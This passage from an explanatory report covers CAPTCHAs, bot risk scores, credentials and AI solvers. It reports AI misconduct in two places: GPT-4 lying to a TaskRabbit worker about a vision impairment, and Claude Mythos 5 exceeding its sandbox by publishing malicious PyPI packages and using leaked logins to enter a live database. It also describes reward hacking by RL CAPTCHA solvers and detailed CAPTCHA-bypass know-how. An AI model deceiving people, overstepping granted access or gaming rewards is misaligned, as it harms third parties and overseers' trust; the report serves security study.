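Google gave the visitors it trusted least heavily distorted text instead of pictures or a tick-box. Programs could already read such text, while people struggled with it. Sivakorn and colleagues inferred that Google was aiming these puzzles at the human workers of solving services. If so, Google was using a test that was harder for people than for programs because it wanted to slow those workers down.

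### Who gets blocked when bots are rare

A score is never perfectly accurate, and the effect of its errors depends on how many visitors are bots. Let b be that share, d the share of bots that score below the threshold, and f the share of people who do. Among the visitors a site blocks, the fraction who are people is

f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + d × b)

In a hypothetical example, a site with 100,000 visits a day flags 90% of bots and 2% of people at a threshold of 0.5, and 70% of bots and 0.5% of people at 0.3.

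| Bots among visitors | Threshold | Bots blocked | People blocked | People as a share of those blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 18,000 | 1,600 | 8% |
| 20% | 0.3 | 14,000 | 400 | 3% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 900 | 1,980 | 69% |
| 1% | 0.3 | 700 | 495 | 41% |

The score is equally accurate in every pair of rows. But when only 1% of visitors are bots, more than two thirds of those blocked at a threshold of 0.5 are people. Lowering the threshold avoids blocking three quarters of these people, but lets through 300 bots a day instead of 100.

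Better detectors wrongly flag fewer legitimate users, but they still flag some. Roundtable's *Invisible, continuous verification*, a sales page for a bot detector, advertises that the detector catches 98.8% of AI agents and wrongly flags 0.2% of legitimate users. If those rates held on a site where one visitor in 1,000 is a bot, the detector would flag about 99 bots and 200 people for every 100,000 visitors.

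A site also has trouble finding out which row of the table applies to it. Detection systems can count only the bots that identify themselves or match a known signature (Fortune, 2026). A site can correct for its detector's errors, but a small mistake in the assumed error rate can change the estimate a lot. Suppose the site above flags 2.88% of visits at the 0.5 threshold. If 2% of people score below the threshold, then 1% of visitors are bots. If 2.5% of people do, then only about 0.4% of visitors are bots, less than half the first estimate.

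If a site gives low scorers a puzzle instead of blocking them, the 1,980 people would each lose perhaps 20 seconds rather than the whole visit. But solving services can pass visible challenges, so many of the bots would get back in too. Sites adopted scores because puzzles no longer worked well, but the scores' mistakes are hard to tolerate without a fallback. A phone code is a stronger fallback, but it takes more effort and some customers will give up. Shopify's Ilya Grigorik, quoted in Shopifreaks (2026), argued that every extra challenge or false positive risks an abandoned purchase.

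hCaptcha (2026) defends the puzzle as a fallback. It sells both invisible detection and puzzles, and maintains that puzzles still slow attackers down and raise their costs, even though programs have become better at solving them. That is the old case for a CAPTCHA as a charge on each visit.

### Tracking, unexplained refusals and secrecy

Scoring visitors on their history requires someone to record it. Sivakorn and colleagues noted that Google's cookie can connect a reCAPTCHA request to a visitor's earlier use of Google services, even if the visitor has logged out or opened a private window. Sites that follow Liu's advice to put v3 on several pages let Google observe more, because most of those pages would never have shown a CAPTCHA.

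Defenders answer that this information spares most people a puzzle. hCaptcha reports that most visitors to its paying customers' sites experience "zero friction". That is a real benefit, given how long people spend on picture grids. But the website decides for its visitors, and those who would rather solve a puzzle than share the information usually can't choose to.

People who protect their privacy may also get worse scores. In tests by Ousat and colleagues, reCAPTCHA v3 gave 0.1 to every AI agent whose browser lacked an established account history, including agents in private windows. The tests don't show what a person in a private window would score, but they suggest that a good history strongly affects the score, and a person in a private window can't supply one. Mozilla's data could help settle the question, because Firefox counts how often users meet CAPTCHAs from five providers and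 separates the counts by privacy setting, according to Mozilla's *Firefox’s CAPTCHA Detection*.

The evidence about wrongly rejected people is still mostly anecdotal. rCAPTCHA's *reCAPTCHA v3 Score Always 0.1?*, a competitor's blog post, cites a long-running complaint on reCAPTCHA's public issue tracker about legitimate requests stuck at 0.1, "with no explanation and no recourse". The post also rightly notes that people who score below a threshold may see only that a form didn't go through, whereas people who fail a picture puzzle know that a test stopped them. Google's answer is, in effect, that the site sets the threshold and can offer another way in. But if the other way is a phone code, people who wanted to stay anonymous have to hand over a phone number.

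Keeping the scoring secret breaks von Ahn and colleagues' rule that a test be public. Their tests could be public because the security came from a problem that no program could yet solve. A risk score doesn't rely on such a problem, so an attacker who knew Google's formula could work out which visitor to imitate. Google therefore scrambles the code that runs in the browser and keeps the rest on its own servers.

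The case for secrecy is that it makes attackers spend time and money. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, calls the premise of a CAPTCHA "economic rather than cryptographic", and on that view anything that makes attackers spend more is fair. But secrecy didn't protect the tick-box for long. Sivakorn and colleagues found the nine-day rule by trial and error, and other researchers have since trained a program on the score. An attacker only has to find out what works, but someone checking whether the score treats people fairly has to know why it works, and Ousat and colleagues warn that no outsider can trace a particular score to a single cause.

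Secrecy also removes the benefit that von Ahn's group had promised, that every broken test would at least advance AI. Passing a test with a nine-day-old cookie, for example, taught nobody anything about machine vision.

### Testing the detectors against AI agents

Independent measurements of how well these systems catch AI agents are scarce, and companies with a product to sell have done some of the testing. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared the company's own Proof of Human with reCAPTCHA v3, hCaptcha, Turnstile and FingerprintJS Pro. The bots were simple scripts, tools that take over a person's real browser, and AI agents. Each kind of bot performed five tasks, such as signing up or writing a review, ten times each, for a total of 150 sessions per detector.

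Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%. Roundtable's own product came first, reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha followed, and the two systems that mainly examine the browser and device came last. Roundtable's explanation is that an AI agent in a real browser has a normal-looking device but types too regularly, never goes back to correct anything, and clicks too precisely.

The benchmark did not test any people, so a detector that flagged every visitor would have scored 100%. The ranking therefore can't show which system a website should prefer. Roundtable calls hCaptcha's score an upper bound. It counted a bot as caught whenever hCaptcha showed a puzzle that the bot didn't solve, and many AI agents refused to try, though most solved the puzzles easily when they did try. Roundtable also tested every bot in its default state, whereas a determined attacker would modify the bot to avoid detection.

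Ousat and colleagues, university researchers who don't sell a detector, offer another reason why reCAPTCHA v3 might do well against agents in their default state. They kept each agent the same and changed only its browser. Agents without an established account history all scored 0.1, while the same agents with one scored between 0.7 and 1.0, however they typed or clicked. Having an account made no difference to Turnstile's verdicts, which depended on whether the browser was genuine and how the agent produced its clicks and keystrokes.

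This conflicts with Roundtable's explanation, at least for v3, which Roundtable classes as a behavioural system. The university experiment is the better evidence because it changed one factor at a time, though it covered only four agents in desktop Chrome, on the researchers' own test sites. If its findings are right, adjusting the threshold wouldn't help against an agent with a good history. Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.7 gives the same verdicts, and a higher one would start to block people who score no better than the agents.

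### From ability to identity

By 2026, many websites no longer wanted to catch every bot. A shop may welcome an AI agent that a customer has sent to buy shoes. Automated browsers are also a normal research tool, and *Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) examines what bot blocking means for studies of the web. Manic (2026) observes in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* that websites previously didn't have to separate "is this a person" from "is this agent allowed". A risk score addresses at most the first question. In several newer schemes, the visitor instead presents a credential that a third party has vouched for.

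*Device attestation* relies on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into a phone or computer. The device uses the key to sign a statement that its hardware and software are genuine, and the website checks the signature. Apple and Google offer versions of this to app makers. The website has to trust the manufacturer, and this gives the manufacturer some control over which devices and browsers can use the web. The website also can't tell from a valid signature who is holding the phone, or whether anyone is.

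*Signed agents* identify themselves as bots. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, the company that runs an agent publishes a public key, and the agent signs each request with the matching private key. This proves which company sent the request, so a site can admit one company's agents and refuse another's. The site must trust the company to keep its key safe and control its customers, and will probably also rely on someone else's list of reputable companies. The signature doesn't show that a person asked for the visit, and bots that pose as people won't sign.

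A *personhood credential* comes from an issuer, such as a government, that checks each applicant and gives every person only one. Cryptography then lets the holder prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing which one. The site can still recognise a returning holder by a fixed pseudonym, but two sites can't link their records of the same person. This comes close to what Manber said Yahoo needed in 2000, a way to tell that somebody is the same person. The system depends on the issuer, who could give out duplicates or refuse people who lack the right documents. Existing identity checks are a poor substitute. *Problems*, a web page on proof of personhood, objects that checks based on an ID and a selfie collect more information than a site needs, and that AI now passes them.

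Cloudflare announced a related plan, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), in June 2026 together with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A site that already knows a user would issue anonymous tokens, which the user's browser would present to other sites (Tarre, 2026, *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard*). The system was not yet live at the end of July.

Sources differ on what a PACT token would prove. According to Cloudflare's announcement, humans and bots would prove that their traffic is not malicious, while Shopifreaks reports that a token proves a human is involved. An honest agent acting without a human could meet only the first description, and a dishonest person could meet only the second.

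All of these credentials can be passed to someone else, which brings back the problem of paid solvers. A personhood credential shows only that a person somewhere passed the issuer's check. If that person rents it out, it reveals no more about the visitor than a bought CAPTCHA answer would. rud.is (2026), a critic of PACT, predicts that abusers will farm tokens at the sites that issue them. Ousat and colleagues have already measured something similar with ordinary reputation, using one established account for several agents and against several defences. In a further experiment with two of the agents, every login they completed with an established account scored 0.9 or higher on reCAPTCHA v3. The account was a one-time expense, whereas a solving service charges for every pass.

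Renting credentials would at least cost more than buying answers. One worker can sell thousands of CAPTCHA answers for accounts at the same site, but if the site allows only one account per credential, a thousand accounts require a thousand people. If a credential rents for $5 a month and the renter uses it to open one account at each of 100 sites, each account costs five cents, ten times the highest price that Ousat and colleagues found for a CAPTCHA. That price would stop much spam, but not ticket touting or fraud.

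Defenders could make lending even harder by tying the credential to one device, which Ousat and colleagues recommend doing through attestation. An attacker would then have to rent the device too, or control it remotely. rud.is objects that hardware attestation would revive Web Environment Integrity, a 2023 Google proposal for devices to vouch for browsers. Google dropped it after protests that it would give a few companies control over access to the web. Defenders could also catch a rented credential by noticing its use at 100 sites in a day, but the sites would have to link those uses, which anonymous credentials are designed to prevent.

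## General AI agents meet CAPTCHAs (2023–2026)

Websites that score their visitors often still show a puzzle to those who score badly, so software's ability to solve puzzles matters. Researchers built most earlier solvers for particular puzzles or trained them on labelled examples, as Plesner's team still did in 2024. A vision-language model can work from the picture and instruction a person would see, and can attempt new types of puzzle without this preparation.

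It can do this because it learned from pictures paired with text on a wide range of subjects. One of the models in *Robot Visions* trained on 400 million such pairs and learned to give matching pictures and phrases a high score. If Google asks for tractors instead of buses, the solver only has to compare the photographs with a different word.

With a general model, the cost of writing a solver for a new puzzle (C in Motoyama and colleagues' formula) may be close to zero. But the model may fail at the puzzle, and an attacker who rents the model pays for every try.

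### The worker GPT-4 asked for help

In the best-known early case, an AI model got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test whether the model could gather resources and act on its own. OpenAI's system card, the safety document it published with the model, says that in one exercise GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

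The testers did more than most retellings suggest. GPT-4 could not operate a browser, so the testers carried out its instructions, and they also suggested using TaskRabbit. The model's own contribution was its side of the conversation with the TaskRabbit worker, including the lie.

The exercise showed that a language model could persuade a person to solve a CAPTCHA, but it did not show whether the model could solve one itself. For the website, the outcome was the same as with any CAPTCHA-solving service.

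### One solver for many kinds of puzzle

By 2025, researchers were using vision-language models on the puzzles themselves. Halligan, a solver by Teoh and colleagues, treats a picture puzzle as a search. It turns the instruction into a goal and whatever the visitor can click or move into a set of possible answers, then looks for the answer that best meets the goal. It ran on GPT-4o, a model rented from OpenAI. *Robot Visions* reports that it solved 60.7% of challenges across 26 types of CAPTCHA, at $0.024 per challenge. It did worse when the pictures contained distractions.

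Another system, Oedipus, handled reasoning CAPTCHAs, in which the visitor has to work out how several objects relate. Its developers found that language models did badly when they tried to solve such a puzzle in one go, so Oedipus has the model break each puzzle into small steps of kinds it can do reliably and do them in order. It solved 63.5% of the puzzles on average.

Specialised programs, such as Google's text reader and Hossen's object detector, had done better than this on single designs, but neither could have solved a puzzle that asked the visitor to turn an animal the right way round. The general solvers gave up some accuracy for breadth, which undermines the old defence of changing the puzzle every few weeks. Changing it could still work if the site picked types that the solver rarely gets right, and an average of 60.7% over 26 types could include some of these.

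The price mattered too. Motoyama and colleagues' break-even formula assumed that software cost nothing to run. If each try costs v, a solver with accuracy a replaces paid answers at price w after

N = C / (a × w − v)

tries, provided that a × w is larger than v. Otherwise the solver never pays for itself, however cheap it was to write. The highest price that Ousat and colleagues found at a solving service was half a cent per CAPTCHA. At that price, each Halligan try replaces about 0.3 cents' worth of paid answers and costs 2.4 cents. On these figures, an attacker would rent such a model only for puzzles that the services could not handle. A model that runs on the attacker's own computer changes the calculation, because v falls to almost nothing.

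### Free models in 500 live sessions

Suphannee Sivakorn, who had led the 2016 study of Google's tick-box, and Samantha Gottlieb tested such models in *Robot Visions*. They ran two free models on an ordinary laptop, without training either on CAPTCHAs. They told Google about the results in September 2026 and did not release the program that attacked live sites.

reCAPTCHA has two main kinds of picture puzzle. One shows nine separate photographs and asks for those that contain, say, a bicycle. The other divides a single photograph into 16 squares and asks for every square that contains part of the object. Sivakorn and Gottlieb collected 1,000 challenges from live websites and had a person mark the right answers. An answer counted as correct only if it included every right square and no wrong one.

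On the nine-photograph challenges, the model that compares pictures with phrases got 58% of 662 exactly right. A version with about a seventh as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got 52%, so the extra size helped only a little. On the divided scenes, judging each square separately solved only 12.7%, because a square may show only a wheel or a strip of road. A second model, which finds objects in the whole scene and draws boxes around them, got 43.5% of 338 challenges right.

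Then they ran the solver in 500 live sessions on demonstration pages and real login pages, allowing it up to 20 challenges per session. The solver used a browser with no history or Google account, so reputation could not help it. It passed 463 sessions, or 92.6%. Half of the successful sessions needed three challenges or fewer and took under a minute.

The difference between 43.5–58% and 92.6% comes largely from retries, as the solver had up to 20 tries per session. If one correct answer had always been enough, a solver with 43.5% accuracy and independent tries would have failed about one session in 90,000. It actually failed 37 in 500, which is close to the result expected from only five tries, where the chance of at least one correct answer is about 94%.

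The solver answered 2,931 challenges to earn 463 passes, or about one pass for every six challenges. Google must often have asked for more than one correct answer, or the solver must have been less accurate on live challenges than on the collected ones. Even so, a solver with a one-in-six chance at each challenge would pass about 97% of sessions if it had 20 tries, and about 60% if it had five. The high session rate therefore depends as much on how many challenges a site allows as on the solver's accuracy.

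Sivakorn and Gottlieb also point to lenient grading. They report that reCAPTCHA may accept a selection that includes a motorcycle's rider as well as the motorcycle, which their strict offline marking would count as wrong. They didn't measure how often this happens, and elsewhere in the paper they say the strict marking mirrors Google's own. Other evidence is mixed. In 2016 reCAPTCHA accepted answers with one wrong picture, but it later rejected nearly all the flawed answers that Hossen's team submitted to one type of puzzle. Leniency probably helped in some sessions, but it can't be the main explanation, because it should have made the pass rate per challenge higher than the offline accuracy suggests, and the rate was much lower.

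The cause of the 37 failures is less clear. The researchers blame Google's continuing suspicion of the visitor rather than wrong answers, because the failed sessions typically ran to the limit of 20 challenges. But a solver that gets more than half of the divided scenes wrong would also use up many tries. Divided scenes made up at least half of the challenges in 36 of the 37 failed sessions, and the researchers also call these scenes the main driver of failure. The two explanations could both be right if Google gives more of the harder puzzles to visitors it distrusts. Distinguishing between them would require answering the same puzzles correctly from a browser that Google distrusts equally.

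### A more accurate model that ran out of time

Sivakorn and Gottlieb also gave 200 challenges of each kind to Claude Sonnet 5, a much larger commercial model from Anthropic. They instructed it in ordinary English and did not train it for the task.

| | Free local models | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine photographs, accuracy | 58% | 95.5% |
| Divided scene, accuracy | 43.5% | 50.5% |
| Average time to choose an answer | under 1 s | 38 s (photographs), 84 s (scene) |
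| Average cost per challenge | almost nothing | $0.15 (photographs), $0.27 (scene) |
| Live sessions passed | 92.6% | no rate reported |

Sonnet 5 was far better on separate photographs, but its lead on divided scenes was small enough to be chance, given the number of challenges. On divided scenes, it usually recognised the object, but its answer differed from the key by one to three squares at the object's edge. Whether such squares count can be a matter of opinion, and the key came from a person who had to decide, for example, whether to include a second motorcycle in the distance. Some errors that look like poor vision may therefore come from different interpretations of the rules.

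In live use, the more accurate model, Sonnet 5, was too slow for some sessions. A reCAPTCHA session expires after about two minutes without a submission, and some puzzles keep replacing the photographs a visitor clicks, so the solver has to look repeatedly before it can submit. Sonnet 5 took 38 seconds per look, which left time for only about three. It consistently passed sessions with one fixed puzzle, but longer sessions often expired. In the few live checks that Sivakorn and Gottlieb made, every failure was a timeout, and the model had chosen the right squares each time.

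These live checks weaken the paper's claim that a person with no technical skill can defeat reCAPTCHA just by instructing an AI assistant. The person would not have to write code, but the setup still relied on a ready-made program to operate the browser. The researchers also reported no success rate for the live trials because they considered them too few and too dependent on the model's speed. The 92.6% figure comes from the small models, which needed a purpose-built program around them, though the researchers had an AI write most of it.

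Savage's case against shorter time limits concerned paid workers, and the timeouts also complicate it. A large model that reasons at length is slower than ordinary visitors, who took 15 to 26 seconds on reCAPTCHA's grids in Searles and colleagues' study. A shorter limit could stop that model, at least until it gets faster. It would not stop the small models, which choose their answers in under a second, and it would turn away some older and disabled visitors.

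### A 1,022-page transcript

The same problem held up one of the most capable models of 2026, outside any study of CAPTCHAs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5, during a hacking exercise, published malicious software on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers install software. The model was instructed to break into a fictional company and told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. It found a document with instructions for the company's staff to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, and decided to publish a harmful one under that name, which required an account.

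In September 2026 Anthropic published a longer assessment and the model's transcript, which runs to 1,022 pages according to *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's page-by-page account of the transcript. Mythos 5 spent pages 45 to 140 trying to build a CAPTCHA solver and eventually got past the first test. It then got past a slider puzzle it met while looking for a phone number. It was stuck on PyPI's CAPTCHA again from page 480 to 505, and took about 150 more pages to understand what was going wrong. If those stretches don't overlap, CAPTCHAs took up roughly a quarter of the transcript.

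The model had trouble recognizing some images and answering in time. According to InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, it read a distorted-text CAPTCHA correctly but struggled with puzzles that asked for the odd animal out, where it compared two almost identical crocodiles and searched for a cat among gorillas. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes an account of how it went over the same images repeatedly and questioned its own conclusions. Even after the model had learned to solve the picture puzzles, the site kept rejecting its answers because it had reasoned for more than two minutes and the challenge had expired. It finally passed by working faster.

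The CAPTCHA delayed the model but didn't stop it. Mythos 5 registered the account and published three versions of the package, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One system leaked its login details during installation, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The session timed out while Mythos 5 was preparing another package.

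Some of the coverage implied that bot protection had stopped the model. Dellinger (2026) is headlined *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs*, but the article says that such models still cannot solve a CAPTCHA "efficiently", which fits the transcript much better. InternetUA's introduction says ordinary bot protection stopped the model, but the article then describes how the model got through. Anthropic's accounts put more weight on the search for an email address and a phone number. According to Anthropic's timeline, Mythos 5 decided to publish the package within its first 70 actions but managed it only around action 1,400 of 1,881.

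A delay that long could have been useful if anyone had been watching, but Anthropic discovered the incident only in July 2026, when it searched old transcripts after OpenAI reported a similar one.

The transcript is weak evidence about how often such a model fails, because it records a single run, in which the model had to improvise a way to see and click the pictures. But it does show that a model capable of breaking into a security company's database can still need many attempts to pick out the odd crocodile in a picture CAPTCHA.

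### Which puzzles remain hard

In *CaptchaAgent*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked more systematically at where such models go wrong. Most agents look at a screenshot and decide what to click. CaptchaAgent first has the model write a plan of the picture that states the exact number of objects and the relations between them. The model then chooses an action, looks again at an enlarged part of the picture, and checks whether its choice stays the same when the picture changes in a way that shouldn't matter, such as being mirrored with "left" and "right" swapped in the instruction.

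This raised the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt by 21 to 26 percentage points over a commercial browser agent on a benchmark of 20 puzzle types. It also beat Oedipus by 9 to 12 points on a separate set of reasoning puzzles. Each comparison used the same models on both sides, so the gains came from the procedure, not a more capable model. Testing a model under one procedure can therefore badly underestimate how well it would do under another.

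Sun and colleagues could trace the model's mistakes because it had written down what it saw. It did best on puzzles about distinct objects and how they relate, such as which one is inside or joined to another. It still had trouble with exact counting, continuous geometry (where the answer is a position or an angle), and performing actions in a set order.

Counting and ordered steps are hard partly because errors compound, as they did in reading long strings of letters. If its errors are independent, a model that detects each of 12 objects 97% of the time detects all 12 only about 69% of the time. Continuous geometry is hard because a rough description such as "near the upper left corner" is enough to tell a dog from a cat, but not to place a dot in exactly the right spot.

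Sun and colleagues offer these weaknesses as guidance for designing new CAPTCHAs. The value of that guidance depends on how well people do on the same puzzles. People were already slow at game-like puzzles, and they can also make mistakes when counting objects in a crowded picture or repeating a sequence. Builders of solvers can also use the findings to decide what to work on next.

The small models in *Robot Visions* were just as uneven within a single type of puzzle. On divided scenes, the object finder solved 73% of the challenges that asked for buses, 36% of those that asked for motorcycles, and none of the 24 that asked for crosswalks. The researchers say this is because a crosswalk is a flat pattern on the ground, and the model never reported one with confidence. Adjusting its settings for each kind of object added only 3 to 5 points. The cruder method of judging each square separately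 solved three of the 24 crosswalk challenges but did worse on every other object.

More capable models can even do worse. *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a solver with access to a simple script that found the correct answer in 0.006 seconds. The AI lost 20 points by overruling the script, while weaker models followed their instructions. Mythos 5 seems to have done something similar when it repeatedly reconsidered the animals. Extra reasoning helps when the first answer is wrong, but otherwise it takes up time and may replace a correct answer with a worse one.

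### What "defeated" means

Whether AI has defeated picture CAPTCHAs depends on the standard. By the 1% standard that Bursztein and colleagues used in 2011, reCAPTCHA's puzzles fell years ago. Measured by the human–machine gap, the result is mixed. People solved 81% of reCAPTCHA's grids in 2023. Sonnet 5 now does better than that on separate photographs and worse on divided scenes, and the free models do worse on both. (The studies used different challenges, so this is a rough comparison.)

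A website's owner cares more about how many unwanted visits end in a pass. The free models do better on this measure, despite being less accurate than people, because they are fast enough to use their retries. The time limit holds back the more accurate model. Attackers also have to consider price. Sonnet 5's correct answers cost about 16 cents each on photographs and 53 cents on scenes, at least 30 times the highest price that Ousat and colleagues found at a solving service. The free models cost less than hired workers, but they can't solve every kind of puzzle that a worker can.

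Reports about the newest models are inconclusive. Schneier compared the Mythos 5 transcript with unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a browser game made of mock CAPTCHAs, and concluded that it was hard to know what to believe. The transcript and the reports could both be true. The game doesn't measure how well a CAPTCHA separates people from programs, since some levels make players guess the rules, and one of Schneier's readers, who had worked in biology for years, could not pass a level that asked for vegetables. To find out whether a puzzle still works, a site owner has to test it against current models under the site's own time limit and retry rules, and repeat the test when new models appear.

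## Solvers that learn from the tests they face (2019–2026)

A site owner who retests a puzzle only when new models appear will miss solvers that improve in between. A CAPTCHA grades every answer, and those grades can train a solver. The usual method is *reinforcement learning*, in which a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to make highly rewarded actions more likely. The rule it uses to choose actions is its *policy*.

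### A program that learned to move a mouse

In *Hacking Google reCAPTCHA v3 using Reinforcement Learning*, Akrout, Feriani and Akrout (2019) applied reinforcement learning to Google's invisible risk score. They treated a web page as a grid. The cursor started near one of the top corners, and at each step the program moved it up, down, left or right until it reached a tick-box or ran out of steps. A run counted as a success if Google gave the visit a score of 0.9. On a grid of 100 by 100 positions, 97.4% of 1,000 runs succeeded.

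The program learned with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm from 1992. It adjusts the policy in the direction

Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × Rₜ, where Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy chooses action aₜ at position sₜ, and Rₜ is the total reward from that step on. Moves that lead to a large reward become more likely. Because γ is slightly below 1, a reward counts for more if it comes sooner, so the program learns to prefer short routes.

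A screen of 1,000 by 1,000 positions has a hundred times as many positions as the original 100 by 100 screen, too many to train on directly. The researchers divided the larger screen into squares of the original size and ran the trained program through the squares on the diagonal, which worked in 96.7% of runs.

The paper presents Google's score as the reward, but it leaves unclear whether the program learned from that score. It describes training the program on a grid and then applying the finished policy to the page. If the training reward was only for reaching the goal, Google's score only measured the result. The paper also doesn't compare the program with a hand-written one that moves to the box in small steps, so the 97.4% isn't evidence that learning helped.

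Cursor movement did affect the score. When each step covered ten pixels, more than 20% of runs failed. But a browser controlled by a script got low scores even when a person moved the mouse, and a connected Google account raised the score. Akrout and colleagues did all their runs on a single page and left open whether Google would spot the pattern across several. Movement may matter less now, since Ousat and colleagues found in 2026 that how an AI agent typed or clicked made no difference to its v3 score.

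It is also unclear what the program clicked on, because Akrout and colleagues write that v3 has no user interface, yet their program moves the mouse pointer to a box. Later papers repeat the headline figure without mentioning these complications. *Attacking Slide Puzzle CAPTCHAs Based on Time and Space Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) reports that the program cracked v3 97.4% of the time, and describes v3 as asking users to click a button. *Dazed & Confused* adds that the attack needed only 2,000 data points for training, but in the original paper 2,000 is the batch size, the number of examples the program processes at a time.

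### Puzzle generators as training environments

Later researchers built their own CAPTCHAs to train solvers on. Imitation CAPTCHAs had already served as labelled examples by 2018, but a solver trained on labelled examples learns to copy the given answers. With reinforcement learning, the solver makes its own attempts. The program that generates the puzzles has the answer to each one, so it can grade any attempt, including a sequence of clicks that nobody has demonstrated. It can also generate new puzzles for as long as training lasts.

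In *CaptchaMind*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated 16,000 training puzzles in eight categories, such as adding up dice, dragging a piece into its gap and clicking icons in a given order. Fifty volunteers tried to tell the generated puzzles from real ones and were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing.

Because the generator places every object in the picture, it also knows where a solver ought to look. The researchers had their model draw boxes around whatever it considered relevant before it answered, and they compared these boxes with the recorded positions. The total reward had three parts:

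R = R_process + R_feedback + R_outcome

The model earned a process reward for matching at least half of the relevant regions with its boxes, a feedback reward for each correct intermediate action, and an outcome reward for solving the puzzle.

The model first learned to copy recorded solutions to half of the puzzles, after which it solved 68.1% of new ones. Reinforcement learning on the other half raised this to 82.9%, or to 78.9% without the process reward, so most of the improvement came from ordinary grading of actions and answers. The researchers used the process reward only in the two categories where the model was still failing more than half the time, and it made a large difference there. In one of them, picking out the pictures that contain a given object, the model's success rate rose from 14.0% to 71.0% with the process reward and to 54.5% without it.

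Reinforcement learning without the copying stage produced a solver that passed only 25.6% of puzzles. The training algorithm has the model attempt each puzzle eight times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If all eight earn the same reward, there is nothing to learn from. Suppose the reward is simply pass or fail, and the model passes with probability p. The chance that n attempts all end the same way is

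pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that all eight attempts fail is 92% if the model passes 1% of the time, 17% if it passes 20% of the time, and under 1% if it passes half the time. A solver therefore learns very little from a puzzle it almost never passes, while one it passes half the time is close to ideal practice. Rewards for partial progress reduce this problem, but they evidently didn't remove it in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

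In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a larger collection, with 50,000 puzzles of 20 types. They ran each puzzle's stored solution in a real browser and kept the puzzle only if the page's checker accepted the result. The same checker then graded the solver during reinforcement learning, so the researchers needed neither human raters nor a model trained to predict their ratings.

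| Solver and test | Untrained | After copying solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, own eight categories | not reported | 68.1% | 82.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, 151 puzzles from another collection | not reported | 29.8% | 66.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, own 20 types | 11.4% | 70.5% | 71.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 26 unfamiliar types | 0.9% | 13.6% | 20.0% |

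Much of the rise from 11.4% to 70.5% came from the model learning to press the submit button, not from getting better at solving puzzles. The untrained model submitted an answer in only 20.5% of its attempts. It averaged 56.6% on the four puzzle types that submit automatically and at most 0.5% on each of the other 16.

Reinforcement learning then added only 1.2 points on the solver's own puzzle types, even though the researchers had picked out 2,643 puzzles that it solved on some attempts and failed on others. The share it solved at least once in five attempts rose even less, from 86.0% to 86.8%. Zhang and colleagues think this suggests that the solver became more reliable on puzzles it could already solve. Wang and colleagues' gain of almost 15 points was much larger, but the two studies used different models, puzzles and rewards, so it's hard to say why the gains differed.

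Two people who solved Zhang and colleagues' test puzzles got 94.1% right. Much of the remaining gap between them and the trained solver came from a few puzzle types, including dice counting, where people got 83.0% and the solver 7.3%. Wang and colleagues' solver got 72.5% on their own dice puzzles, but Zhang and colleagues' version can spread the dice over up to six pictures. How hard dice counting is for programs therefore depends on how the generator draws the puzzle, and the version that resists programs is also slow for people, who took a median of 31 seconds to add up the dice.

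Neither study trained on a live service or dealt with risk scores. Wang and colleagues came closer to real use, testing their solver on 100 screenshots from live websites, of which it got 71.0% right. Zhang and colleagues note that their solver's clicks and drags can't reproduce the mouse movements that behavioural detectors examine.

### Shortcuts in the reward

Zhang and colleagues gave their solver partial credit because a reward for correct answers alone would have left it little to learn from on hard puzzles. A correct answer earned 1, and a wrong one earned up to 0.35 depending on how close it came, with a small deduction for long attempts.

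The final formula was partly a response to shortcuts that appeared during training. A bonus for submitting any answer encouraged the solver to make one low-effort move and submit at once. When long attempts carried no penalty, the solver could use all 15 allowed turns without committing to an answer. Researchers call this behaviour *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues responded by giving the bonus only when the solver was at least halfway to the correct answer, and by penalizing extra turns. These changes closed loopholes in the partial credit around the final-answer check, which had been sound throughout.

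The check on the answer can also be too loose. In one type of puzzle, curved lines divide a picture into regions, and the visitor has to click the largest. Zhang and colleagues' checker uses the region's exact outline, whereas some other collections accept any click within a rectangle around the target. When the researchers graded the same clicks by both rules, one general-purpose computer-use model scored 33.0% by the outline and 77.5% by the rectangle. Even a random click inside the rectangle would have landed in the region 61.6% of the time. They compared the rules only in testing, but a solver trained on the looser rule would get little extra reward for learning the region's shape.

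### A recogniser with its own teacher

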